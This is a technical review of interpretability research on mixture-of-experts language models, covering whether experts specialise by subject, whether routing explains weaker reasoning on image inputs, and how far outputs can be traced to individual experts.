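Most experts probably don't have one job that a short label could describe. In the two text models where researchers have tested this most directly, the features that best predict when a given expert runs come from many topics, such as injuries, computer code and electronic components. An expert can still run far more often on one subject than on others, so this result doesn't contradict the subject preferences that researchers have found for images. Researchers don't yet know whether the experts that process images are equally mixed.

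### Two hypotheses

Text and images contain many more topics and patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) calls these small categories micro-domains. For example, anatomy, diseases and medical procedures are three micro-domains within medicine.

Under single-subject specialisation, related micro-domains go to the same expert. One expert might handle anatomy, diseases and procedures, and "medicine" would describe it well. Under superposed specialisation, an expert handles unrelated micro-domains, such as diseases, C++ code and cooking spices. The name comes from superposition, in which a neural network represents more concepts than it has neurons because each neuron helps represent several.

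Whether an expert has one job or several matters to an auditor who wants to label experts. Suppose an expert runs often on text about toxic chemicals. If that is its only subject, the auditor could treat its activation as an alarm, or remove it to weaken the model's knowledge of poisons. If the expert also handles spices and C++ code, the alarm would go off during harmless conversations, and removing the expert could damage unrelated abilities. The label "toxic chemicals" would also leave out most of what the expert does, including anything harmful that the auditor's test inputs didn't cover.

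### Splitting a vector into features

To test the hypotheses, researchers need a list of micro-domains that doesn't depend on their own idea of what the subjects are. Lasy and colleagues get one from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a vector *x*, it computes

*z* = TopK(*A*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

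*x̂* = *b* + Σ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

The matrix *A* and the offsets *b* and *c* give every dictionary entry a score, and TopK sets all but the highest scores to zero. The second line adds up the directions *d*ᵢ of the remaining entries. Training makes the reconstruction *x̂* as close to *x* as possible.

Each dictionary entry is a feature. The autoencoders for GPT-OSS-20B have 131,072 features per layer, about 45 for each number in the vector, and use about 64 or 128 per token. Because so few can be active at once, each feature tends to respond to something specific, such as the names of electronic components. A language model can then describe the feature from the texts that activate it most.

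Lasy and colleagues match features to experts using a margin, which is an expert's logit minus the logit it must exceed to be selected. In the earlier example, the logits are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and two experts are selected. Expert 2 must exceed 0.5, so its margin is 0.5. Expert 3 must exceed 1.0, so its margin is −0.5. The gradient of the margin is used to estimate how much each feature contributes to it. If a feature contributes 0.6 to expert 2's margin, the router would probably not select expert 2 without that feature.

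A feature's score for an expert is its average positive contribution on tokens that the expert processed, minus the same average on other tokens. Each feature counts towards at most one expert, with higher scores taking priority.

### The cluster test

For each expert, the researchers took the 20 features with the highest scores and had a language model describe them. They sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters and counted how many clusters each expert's features occupied. An expert with a single subject should occupy one. Twenty features scattered at random over 50 equal clusters would occupy

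50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6.

| | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|
| Single subject | 1 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (small text model, 64 experts per layer) | 10.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (32 experts per layer) | 11.3 |
| Random features | 16.6 |

The result is strong evidence against the idea that each expert handles one narrow subject, but it doesn't show how unrelated an expert's topics are. A true medical expert could span separate clusters for drugs, anatomy and hospitals, so predicting exactly one cluster is very strict. The figure for random features is also uncertain, since clusters of unequal size would lower it. Shuffling the same features among the experts would give a better comparison. The counts come from only one late layer in each model.

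Some experts process several kinds of text that seem unrelated. One expert in layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B processes words for bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the ends of brand names, and words such as "diode" and "resistor". Another processes both instructions for C and C++ compilers and mentions of spices and herbs.

Lasy and colleagues also ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts and code, through GPT-OSS-20B. For each expert, they divided the share of its tokens that came from each source by that source's share of all tokens. Most ratios were close to one, whereas experts specialised by source would have ratios near zero for most sources and very high ratios for a few. Some experts did have much higher ratios for code or scientific papers. The test is evidence only against specialisation in subjects that match the 16 sources,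 and load balancing can hide specialisation in a subject that many tokens share.

### How accurate are the labels?

RouterInterp also labels experts. It takes an expert's top 45 features and collects passages where each feature was active, including some in which the expert ran and some in which it didn't. A language model then compares these passages to describe when the expert runs.

To score a description, a second language model reads it and guesses which of 100 new passages contain tokens that went to the expert. The correct answer is yes for 15 of them. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of yes answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the expert's passages that get a yes):

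F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Always answering yes gives 0.26.

| Basis of the label | GPT-OSS-20B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert has the largest effect | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Sparse autoencoder features (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp's labels are the best of the three but still unreliable. On GPT-OSS-20B, precision averaged 0.47 and recall averaged 0.64. A label with those averages would match about 10 of the 15 correct passages and about 11 incorrect ones. Increasing the number of features from 25 to 45 made the average label about 90 tokens longer but raised the score by only about 0.03.

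### One task instead of one subject?

Experts might have narrow tasks that cut across subjects. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue for this in *The Expert Strikes Back*, with examples from three text models. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes chemical and biological terms with endings such as "-amine".

The researchers' labels describe the passages where an expert changes a token's vector the most, measured by the size of its output times its router weight. Most labels scored above 0.8. They also wrote test sentences from the labels of 30 OLMoE experts, each with a word that the expert should promote. The expert was usually among the eight experts that contributed most to that word. On sentences written for other experts, the router didn't select it at all in 80% of cases.

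Lasy and colleagues point out that this study's scoring was easier than theirs. Half of the test passages were positive, so always answering yes would have scored 0.67, and the positive passages came from the expert's strongest activations. Under their scoring, the same method produced the results in the middle row of the table above, and 19% of the OLMoE labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

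This comparison is a little unfair to Herbst and colleagues, because their labels describe when an expert has a large effect, not every time it runs. An expert may have one conspicuous task and also process a lot of other text with less effect. *SAE Interprets MoE*, which accounts for router weights when dividing features among experts, also finds some narrow specialists. For example, some experts' main features concern front-end web code rather than code in general.

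The disagreement also depends on what "unrelated" means. Bruises and diodes have little in common as subjects, but an expert might process both in the same way, for example by completing a rare word that the model has split into pieces. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs by meaning or by the processing they need. If the grouping is by processing, an expert could have one describable job, but a label such as "completes technical terms" would be little use to an auditor searching for knowledge of poisons.

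### Why would unrelated topics share an expert?

Lasy and colleagues offer two theoretical arguments, the first of which concerns interference. If two features often occur together, an expert that handles both has to produce two outputs at once, and these can distort each other. Diseases and spices rarely occur in the same token's vector, so one expert can handle both with little interference. Training may therefore favour sending unrelated topics to the same expert.

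Even if this argument is right, the neurons inside an expert could have clear roles. One neuron could respond to injuries and another to diodes, even though the router sends both topics to the same expert. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) studied tiny artificial models with 100 features and ten experts. Some experts represented certain features separately from all others, and these experts generally ran less often overall but much more often when their own features were present. In real text models, Herbst and colleagues found that single neurons inside experts tracked concepts such as parts of speech more cleanly than neurons in dense models did. Neurons may therefore be easier to label than whole experts, and *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) uses neurons to study specialisation within and across experts.

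The second argument, that load balancing over a small batch spreads each subject over many experts, fits Qiu and colleagues' results, but it is less clear that it explains the two models in the cluster test. OpenAI hasn't published the batch size for GPT-OSS-20B. OLMoE's batches contained 4 million tokens, enough for a wide variety of texts, so the argument probably doesn't apply to it unless its developers balanced the load over smaller groups.

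Both arguments remain plausible explanations rather than demonstrated causes, because Lasy and colleagues studied finished models and didn't train new ones under different conditions.

### Routes follow hidden states

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain specialisation through the router's mathematics. Because *r* = *Wh*, the logits of two tokens *s* and *t* differ by *W*(*h*ₛ − *h*ₜ). The size of this difference has a limit:

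‖*r*ₛ − *r*ₜ‖ ≤ σ‖*h*ₛ − *h*ₜ‖,

where σ is the most that *W* can stretch any vector. If σ is 2 and the hidden states are 0.1 apart, no logit can differ by more than 0.2. If every selected expert also leads every unselected one by more than 0.4, both tokens must take the same route. The researchers prove a tighter version that measures stretching only along the directions in which real hidden states vary most, plus a remainder that is usually small.

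The bound doesn't hold in reverse. Qwen3-VL's router maps a hidden state of 2,048 numbers to 128 logits, so at least 1,920 independent directions in that state have no effect on routing.

This account fits well with superposed specialisation. If the hidden state is roughly a sum of feature directions, an expert's logit is roughly

*r* ≈ Σ *z*ᵢ(*w* · *d*ᵢ),

where *w* is the expert's row of *W*, leaving out a constant. A row that points partly towards "bruise" and partly towards "diode" gives the expert a high logit when either feature is strong. Wang and colleagues conclude that understanding expert specialisation is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, which is an unsolved problem even in dense models.

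They also found several routing patterns that are hard to explain by subject. In one experiment, they compared how three mixture-of-experts models routed solutions written by 60 models to 30 competition mathematics questions. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the selections. When two models answered the same question, their solutions shared only about 60% of these experts, which is no more than the overlap between one model's solutions to different questions. Repeated solutions to the same question by the same model overlapped much more.

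Routing therefore depended at least as much on who wrote a solution as on which problem it solved. But all 30 questions were mathematical, so the experiment doesn't rule out experts for mathematics as a whole. The 60% figure also means little without a baseline. If the load were perfectly even, each set would contain 80% of the experts, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 67%.

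Routing on the prompt also did not reliably predict routing during the answer. Wang and colleagues gave a text model called Ling-mini pairs of related prompts, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain or in mathematical language. The model used nearly identical experts for both prompts in a pair. Once it began to answer, the routes stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. This difference could not be predicted from the prompts, so an auditor who logs routing only on the prompt would miss the divergence.

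The late layers of GPT-OSS-20B used nearly the same experts to read even an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, which made predictions less than 10% worse on prompts but much worse on answers. They suspect that while the model reads a prompt, these layers are already preparing the stock phrases that begin its answers. ERNIE-4.5-21B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, showed no comparable convergence on the same experts.

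### Do the image findings disagree?

Marsili and colleagues found that image tokens were grouped by subject in the router's input, not in its choices, so their finding need not conflict with these results. Image tokens with similar hidden states should get similar experts, as Wang and colleagues' account implies.

Marsili and colleagues also found that some experts run more often on medical images, but a preference of this kind doesn't amount to a single job. Suppose an expert processes 20% of the tokens from medical images and 5% of all other tokens. If medical images supply 5% of the tokens a model receives, they make up only

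0.05 × 0.20 / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

of the expert's work. The expert is four times as likely to run on a medical token as on another token, yet 83% of the tokens it processes have nothing to do with medicine. Lasy and colleagues make the same point about experts that seem to specialise in Spanish.

Image experts could still be more coherent than text experts. Lasy and colleagues tested only text, as did Wang and colleagues, so the existing measurements can't settle the question.

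### A test for multimodal models

A decisive experiment would repeat the cluster test on a multimodal model, separately for image and text tokens. Its inputs would include photographs, medical scans, charts, screenshots and ordinary text in realistic proportions. It would compare the results with those from features shuffled among the experts, not with a formula that assumes equal clusters.

The tools to test this largely exist. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller relative of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B that has no experts. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 its own dictionary of 512 features. The dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variation in the experts' outputs, compared with 38.7% when the pairing of experts and dictionaries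 changed at random from text to text. But the study used only text and didn't test whether people can interpret the features.

Images make the features harder to compare. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) reports that a concept may have one direction in image vectors and another in text vectors. An autoencoder trained on both might then learn two features for "dog", which would make an expert look more mixed than it is. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) trained separate autoencoders on image tokens, text tokens and both, and preferred the text-only one because reconstructing image tokens moved the features further from those of the original language model. The experiment would therefore need separate autoencoders for images and text, and captioned pictures to match features that represent the same concept.

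Researchers would also have to remove experts and measure which abilities get worse. Gemma 4 is a better choice for this than Qwen3-VL. When Ge and colleagues switched off every routed expert for image tokens only, average accuracy on five visual tests fell by 25.5 points in Gemma 4 and 3 points in Qwen3-VL. If other experts can do a removed expert's job, researchers would need to remove several experts with the same label at once.

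| Measurement | Single-subject specialisation | Superposed specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters among an expert's top features | Far fewer than with shuffled features | Nearly as many as with shuffled features |
| All tokens that the expert processes | Mostly one subject | Many unrelated subjects |
| Damage after removal | Mostly in the labelled subject | In several unrelated subjects |

An expert could have one describable job in one modality but not in another. For example, it might process only medical scans among image tokens but unrelated words among text tokens, so an auditor would need a separate label for each modality.

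## Can routing explain why a model reads an image correctly but reasons badly?

Routing may explain part of this failure, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it does. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Thinking*, argue that images divert tokens from the experts a model needs for reasoning. When they raised the router scores of those experts, three multimodal models solved slightly more problems. The choice of experts therefore affects accuracy on these problems, but the original choice may have been poor for reasons other than the image.

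### The same problems as text and as images

Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B the 500 problems of MATH500, a mathematics test, as text and as three kinds of image of the same text. For every problem that Qwen3-VL solved as text but not as an image, they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether Qwen3-VL had misread the problem or had read it correctly but reasoned badly.

| Format | Correct | Solved only as text | Reasoning errors among these |
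|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 92.8% | | |
| Image, printed font | 89.0% | 22 | 15 (68%) |
| Image, handwriting font | 88.2% | 26 | 19 (73%) |
| Image, handwriting font on a grey grid | 87.4% | 29 | 20 (69%) |

In an example of a reasoning error from another test, a beanstalk is 4 feet tall and doubles in height every day, and the question is when it will pass a window at 20 feet. The model read all of this from the pictures but counted the starting height as day 1, so it answered four days instead of three.

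The labels are less certain than the percentages make them look, because GPT-5.2 had only the written answer to judge from. A misread symbol that the model never wrote out can look like a reasoning error. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a cleaner method, in which models transcribe an image in one pass and solve the transcribed problem as plain text in a second. Xu and colleagues instead asked for a transcription at the start of a single answer, which lowered accuracy slightly on all three image versions.

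### The routing distraction hypothesis

Images and text seem to share a representation of digits in layers 8 to 42 of the model. Xu and colleagues tested this by swapping concept vectors, which are directions in the hidden state that represent particular digits, and the swap worked in more than 90% of cases in those layers. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the model reasons badly because it represents digits in pictures differently from typed ones. The researchers concede that the model may align diagrams and spatial relationships less well.

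They then looked for experts that specialise in mathematics. Their method closely follows *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of text models. An expert's score is the share of tokens it processes in text on a subject minus the share it processes in general text. An expert that processes 45% of tokens in mathematics problems and 10% in general text scores 0.35, above the threshold of 0.3.

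Xu and colleagues propose an explanation they call routing distraction, in which the model extracts the right information from an image, but the router then selects too few of the experts that could reason about it. In Qwen3-VL, the mathematics experts clustered in the middle layers and the visual experts in the early and late ones. When accuracy on the image version of a problem was lower, the routes for the image and text versions also differed more in the middle layers, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence.

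The correlation is weak evidence because it rests on three image versions, and the best and worst differ by only eight problems out of 500. Three values would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The font could also explain the pattern. Sun and colleagues tested four lettering styles and found that handwriting consistently lowered accuracy the most. Unfamiliar lettering changes the tokens' hidden states, and Wang and colleagues argue that routes depend on hidden states. Handwriting could therefore change the routes and lower accuracy without the routes causing the errors.

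Bandarkar and colleagues found a similar correlation in a broader comparison of English with 12 other languages. The models did worse in languages whose middle-layer routes differed more from those for English. The correlation was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE, but only −0.40 to −0.60 in GPT-OSS-20B.

### Raising the scores of the mathematics experts

Because a correlation can't separate these explanations, Xu and colleagues changed the routing directly while the model ran. They raised the router logit of each selected expert:

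*r*′ = *r* + λ*s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the logits in that layer and λ sets the strength of the boost. In the earlier example with logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, *s* is 1.08. With λ = 0.5, a boost to expert 3 raises its logit from 0.5 to 1.04, so it takes expert 2's place. If expert 1 is the mathematics expert, the selection stays the same, but expert 1's weight rises from 0.73 to 0.82. The boost therefore changes both which experts run and how much each one contributes.

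Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 in Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL and to 0.2 in Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which runs only one routed expert per token. As a control, they boosted an equal number of random experts in each layer by the same amount. Three tests were text problems turned into images: MATH500 and the chemistry and physics questions from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The other three used diagrams or illustrated scenes. For the science tests, the researchers boosted experts associated with those subjects. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

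| Test | Kimi-VL, boost | Kimi-VL, random | Qwen3-VL, boost | Qwen3-VL, random | Llama 4 Scout, boost | Llama 4 Scout, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | +2.24 | −0.66 | +1.22 | −3.02 | +1.25 | −0.15 |
| Chemistry | +2.35 | +0.13 | +2.15 | −5.38 | +0.81 | −0.80 |
| Physics | +2.98 | −0.73 | +1.16 | −4.65 | +1.38 | −0.95 |
| MathVerse | +3.17 | −1.02 | +1.91 | −1.51 | +1.02 | −1.52 |
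| MATH-Vision | +2.31 | −1.31 | +1.65 | −2.30 | +1.64 | −0.66 |
| GSM8K-V | +1.06 | −1.29 | +0.83 | −1.07 | +0.91 | −0.68 |
| Average | +2.36 | −0.81 | +1.48 | −2.99 | +1.17 | −0.79 |

All 18 results improved with the boost, and 17 of the 18 random controls got worse. The largest gain, 3.17 points, raised Kimi-VL's score on MathVerse from 35.4% to 38.6%. Some of the other gains are small. With the boost, Qwen3-VL answered one more physics question correctly out of 86, and two more chemistry questions out of 93.

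The boost recovered only part of what the models lost by reading images instead of text. On MATH500, Qwen3-VL's gain of 1.22 points closed about 27% of the gap between handwritten images and text. Kimi-VL's gain on MathVerse closed about 30% of its gap.

Forcing the selected experts to the top of the ranking worked much less well. It raised Kimi-VL's average by 0.7 points but lowered Qwen3-VL's by 2.8 and Llama 4 Scout's by 3.3, so models evidently need the other experts too.

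### Did the boost correct a distraction?

The best evidence for the hypothesis is that the effect depended on which experts and layers were boosted. When Xu and colleagues chose experts using school arithmetic problems instead of the text version of MathVerse, Qwen3-VL's gain on MathVerse fell from 1.91 to 0.25 points, and Llama 4 Scout did worse than with no boost. Qwen3-VL's average improved when the boost covered layers 6 to 42, but fell slightly below its original level when the boost also included the late layers.

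However, the same result could come from a boost that makes the models better at mathematics in any format, so it does not show that routing caused the gap between images and text. Ruling this out would require boosting the same experts on the text versions, which the researchers did not do. If text scores also rose by 1.2 points, the gap would be unchanged.

Bandarkar and colleagues did make the equivalent comparison. Boosting mathematics experts in three text models raised average scores in languages other than English by 1.4 to 2.6 points but lowered English scores by 0.4 to 2.4 points. In these tests, the boost helped mainly in languages where the models had been weaker.

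The boost might also help with text problems. On MathVerse, it raised Qwen3-VL's image score from 69.3% to 71.2%, even though the model already did better with images than with the text version (67.3%), which can't convey everything in the diagrams.

Routers also make poor choices when there are no images. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used correct solutions to hard mathematics problems to test 32 alternative sets of experts for each token in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a text model. On the 7% of tokens hardest to predict, the best set raised the average probability of the correct token from 40% to 61%. Picking the best of many sets in hindsight exaggerates the router's errors, but the result suggests that better routes exist for text.

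The random control also has a weakness. Xu and colleagues chose the mathematics experts because the model already used them often on mathematical problems, whereas it seldom uses a random expert on them. Boosting a rarely used expert may do harm for reasons unrelated to its subject. The control rules out that any disturbance of the router would help, but boosting any frequently used expert might still help, whatever its subject.

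The size of the gains is also uncertain because the average gains in the table are the highest that Xu and colleagues found across the strengths and layer ranges they compared, so part of each gain may come from picking the best of several settings. For MathVerse and GSM8K-V, they also chose the experts using text versions of the test problems.

The study therefore establishes the modest causal claim that raising these experts' scores improves accuracy on image problems. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the link between different routes and bad reasoning is still a correlation.

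### Image tokens or answer tokens?

The correlation and the boost also concern different tokens. Xu and colleagues compared routes while the models read the problem, but the boost stayed on while the models wrote the answer. The gain could come entirely from the boost during the answer, even if the router had handled the image tokens well.

Removal experiments by Ge and colleagues make this more likely. Qwen3-VL lost only 3 points when they switched off its routed experts for image tokens, but 45 when they switched them off for text tokens, which include both the question and the answer. Kimi-VL's losses were 2 and 37 points. Neither model seems to depend much on which experts process its image tokens, so differences in routing for those tokens are unlikely to cause bad reasoning.

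This objection is limited because Ge and colleagues mostly tested perception, not multi-step mathematics. They also found that reading text in images depends on experts at image positions, with losses of 10 points in Qwen3-VL and 17 in Kimi-VL, and the MATH500 images consist entirely of text. But damage to reading should mainly make the model misread problems, whereas the hypothesis is about problems it read correctly.

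### Models without routers have the gap too

Dense models also do worse on images than on text, so routing can't be the general explanation. Sun and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, which has no experts, on school mathematics problems. It solved 93.6% of them as text but 30.7% as images, mainly because it stopped writing out its reasoning when given images. Across their tests, its answers averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images. After they trained it on its own text-mode solutions paired with images, it solved 92.7% of the image problems.

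Shorter reasoning doesn't obviously explain the results of Xu and colleagues, whose gap on MATH500 was much smaller. They also report that the larger Qwen3-VL tends to reason at excessive length. Comparing the lengths of its answers to the text and image versions would be an easy check.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, offer an explanation that would apply to models with and without experts. In three dense models, the vectors of image tokens resembled those of equivalent text only in later layers, too late to be much use to the tokens that follow. The researchers copied the later vectors back into earlier layers and reran the model. Accuracy on image tasks rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between image and text tasks. Unlike Xu and colleagues, they tried the same change on text, where the gains were smaller in 79% of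 cases.

This intervention closed about as much of the gap as boosting experts did on MATH500, in a model with no router to adjust. If image vectors also align late in a mixture of experts, the router will score unfamiliar vectors in the middle layers and select different experts. Boosting experts might then compensate for that selection without correcting the late alignment that causes it.

Images of text are also an unusually easy case. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in prompts with matching pictures, which lowered accuracy by 13.5 to about 20 points. The loss was much smaller when the pictures showed only the words themselves. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from having to recognise what natural images depict, a step the MATH500 comparison excludes by design.

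### A stronger test

A better experiment would choose the experts, layers and boost strength on one set of problems and measure the effect on another. It would apply the boost to both formats and count only how much more the image format gains than the text format. A boost that adds 1.2 points for images and 1.0 for text would close the gap by 0.2 points. Applying the boost separately to the image, the question and the answer would show where the effect arises.

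Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, show how to build better controls. They boosted the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B used most for Chinese religious words, which made English religious words more likely. The effect was 3.7 times as large as with experts that run equally often and 6.6 times as large as with experts with outputs of similar size, so it depended on which experts they boosted, not only on how active those experts were. Yet boosting topic experts barely changed what the model wrote, so a test of reasoning has to score finished answers as well as probabilities.

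Researchers could also measure what a single expert contributes. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) runs a text model on an intact prompt and a corrupted one. It then replaces one expert's contribution in the corrupted run with its contribution from the intact run, without changing the routing. The expert matters if this restores the right answer more than doing the same for other active experts in the layer. For a multimodal model, the text version of a problem could serve as the intact prompt and the image version as the corrupted one.

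The most direct test of the hypothesis would be to swap routes between the image and text versions of a problem. Image and text tokens don't correspond one to one, but researchers could give the model the same partly written solution after both versions, so that the answer tokens line up. They would then force the image run to use the experts selected in the text run, and the reverse. If distraction causes the errors, using the text run's experts should remove many of them from the image run, and using the image run's experts should introduce similar errors into the text run. If neither swap changes accuracy much, the difference in routes is a symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

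## Can an output be traced to the experts that produced it?

An output can be only partly traced to the experts that produced it. An auditor can calculate exactly what each selected expert added to a token's vector in its own layer. Establishing how that addition affected the final answer is much harder, because the output of later layers depends on it and other experts may compensate when it is missing. The few attempts to trace whole outputs through mixtures of experts have used small sets of text prompts.

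### A large weight doesn't mean a large effect

An expert's contribution to its layer is its router weight multiplied by its output, so the weight alone does not measure the expert's responsibility for the result. In the earlier four-expert example, experts 1 and 2 have weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If their outputs have lengths of 1 and 5, their contributions have lengths of 0.73 and 1.35, so the expert with the lower weight changes the vector more. The weight also does not show whether an expert made the model's answer more or less likely.

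Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether an expert's routing weight predicts its effect on the output in three text models. At 200 token positions in each of five layers per model, they set the output of the highest-weighted active expert to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token, then did the same for the lowest-weighted active expert. Removing the highest-weighted expert did reliably more damage in only one of the 15 layers, the last layer of OLMoE. None of four measures averaged over a whole body of text, including how often an expert runs, reliably predicted the damage in any layer. With 200 positions per layer, the test could have missed weak effects.

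In Qwen1.5-MoE, experts with higher routing weights tended to move the token's vector further, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.74. But how far an expert moved the vector was only loosely related to its importance for the predicted word, with correlations of 0.08 to 0.39.

Weights are more informative when researchers compare different weights for the same expert. Athmaram and colleagues forced experts associated with religious words into the selection at different weights. At a weight of 0.42, close to that of a typical top-ranked expert, religious words became 3.45 times as likely as normal. At 0.125 the effect disappeared. Random experts didn't make these words more likely than normal at any weight.

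### What removing an expert measures

An ablation removes part of a model to see what changes. With experts there are two common ways to do this, and they measure different things. Researchers can bar the router from selecting the expert, in which case the next-ranked expert takes its place. If they bar expert 2 in the four-expert layer, expert 3 runs instead, with a weight of 0.18, and expert 1's weight rises from 0.73 to 0.82. The layer's output changes by

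0.09 *E*₁(*h*) + 0.18 *E*₃(*h*) − 0.27 *E*₂(*h*),

so the result depends on three experts. Alternatively, researchers can let the router select expert 2 and set its output to zero, as Engmann and colleagues did. The change is then just −0.27 *E*₂(*h*), with no substitute in that layer.

Either method changes the vector that later routers receive, so different experts may run in later layers. Researchers can measure the effect of this rerouting by repeating the ablation with the later routes held fixed. If removing an expert lowers an answer's probability by 10 percentage points normally and by 4 with fixed routes, rerouting accounts for the other 6. A published ablation result is hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers ran.

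Ablations can also make useful experts look dispensable. Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of the eight active experts from single layers of OLMoE, starting with the highest-weighted. In the five layers they tested between layer 0 and layer 9, removing seven made the correct next token at most about 8% less likely on average. In the last layer, layer 15, it became about 35% less likely. The median token in that layer was almost unaffected, but for one token in twenty, the correct token became at least 14 times less likely. An auditor looking for rare harmful outputs needs to examine those few tokens as well as the average.

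Athmaram and colleagues found no reliable effect when they removed one expert that the model had selected by itself. They used 64 prompts about religion and 64 about clock times, and compared each removal with the removal of another active expert. They suggest that the model may compensate for a single missing expert. If so, an expert may have contributed to an output even if removing it has no effect, and researchers would have to remove whole groups or sequences of experts.

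### Sharing credit among experts

An expert's contribution also depends on which other experts ran with it. Suppose two experts both promote the word "red". Either one alone raises the word's probability from 40% to 70%, and both together raise it to 75%, a gain of 35 points. Removing either one lowers the probability by only 5 points, so the two single removals account for 10 of the 35 points. Adding up what each expert contributes on its own gives 60 points, far more than the actual gain.

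Shapley values, a method from game theory, solve this by averaging an expert's effect over every order in which the experts could be added. Each expert in the example gets 17.5 points. This takes 2⁸ = 256 runs per token for the eight experts in one layer, which is feasible, but more than 10¹¹⁵ runs for the 384 experts that process a token in Qwen3-VL.

Experts in real models overlap. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) measured how much of a token's vector lies in the directions that each expert usually processes, using three text models. They set aside the part that the higher-ranked selected experts already covered, then measured how much of the remainder the next selected expert covered. In all 39 comparisons, it covered more than the best unselected expert. But its lead was always smaller alongside the experts that the router had chosen than alongside alternative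 ones. The router seems to choose several experts suited to the same features of a token rather than dividing the features among them.

Overlapping experts are not necessarily redundant. With the routes held fixed, adding the next expert improved predictions in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. In the last layer of OLMoE, the second-ranked expert reduced prediction error about 30 times as much as the eighth. Tian and colleagues recommend testing any removal with the remaining experts in place, because removing one expert changes the value of the others.

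### Experts that didn't run

In a dense model, every neuron has an activation for every token, even if it is close to zero. Unselected experts have none, so a recording of one run contains nothing about what they would have done. Gradient-based methods also attribute none of the output to them, even when an expert narrowly missed selection and would have changed the answer. Researchers can run an unselected expert anyway, but the token may be of a kind that the expert never received in training.

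Data are also scarce for experts that rarely run. Each expert in Qwen3-VL processes 8/128 = 6.25% of tokens on average, or 62,500 out of a million. An expert that runs on one token in a thousand would provide only 1,000 examples from the same million. If one in a thousand of those involves a dangerous topic, an auditor has only one example of how the expert handles it.

### How many routes can a test cover?

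Qwen3-VL selects 8 of 128 experts for each token in each layer, which allows about 1.43 trillion sets per layer and about 10⁵⁸³ routes through its 48 layers. A test of a million tokens covers at most a million sets per layer, fewer than one in a million of those possible.

Tests can only sample the routes that tokens take through the experts. If a fraction *p* of tokens take a certain kind of route, the chance that *n* independent tokens all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, *n* must be about 3/*p*, so finding a route that one token in a million takes requires about 3 million tokens. The true number is higher because neighbouring tokens come from the same text or picture and so are not independent. The calculation also fails if users send a different mix of inputs from the one in the test.

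The raw count exaggerates the problem, because routes follow strong patterns. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) counted routes in two versions of a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer, one with independent routers and one with constrained routes. If one expert is counted per layer, about 10²⁹ routes are possible. Over 7.18 million tokens, the two versions used 5.1 million and 6.3 million distinct routes, so exact routes rarely repeated. But after the researchers aligned the numbering of the experts across layers, the choices in consecutive layers matched 62% of the time in one version and 86% in the other, compared with about 6% for random choices. An auditor should therefore expect to keep seeing new routes, but mostly ones that vary only slightly from familiar routes.

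Some of these patterns have recognisable meanings. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, recorded the top-ranked expert in nine consecutive layers of GPT-OSS-20B for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with the same sequence of experts often had similar meanings despite different spellings. One sequence grouped English and Chinese words for exhibitions, and another grouped brand names. Ye and colleagues conclude that sequences are easier to interpret than single experts. Their analysis leaves out the lower-ranked experts, and tokens with a unique sequence belong to no group.

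Ye and colleagues also split each hidden state into the part that affects the router's logits and the part that doesn't. The first part predicted the current layer's top expert 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. The second part predicted the next layer's top expert 65% to 75% of the time. Information that has no effect on one routing decision can therefore affect the next, so tracing a route means examining the expert outputs that later routers use as well as the information each router uses immediately.

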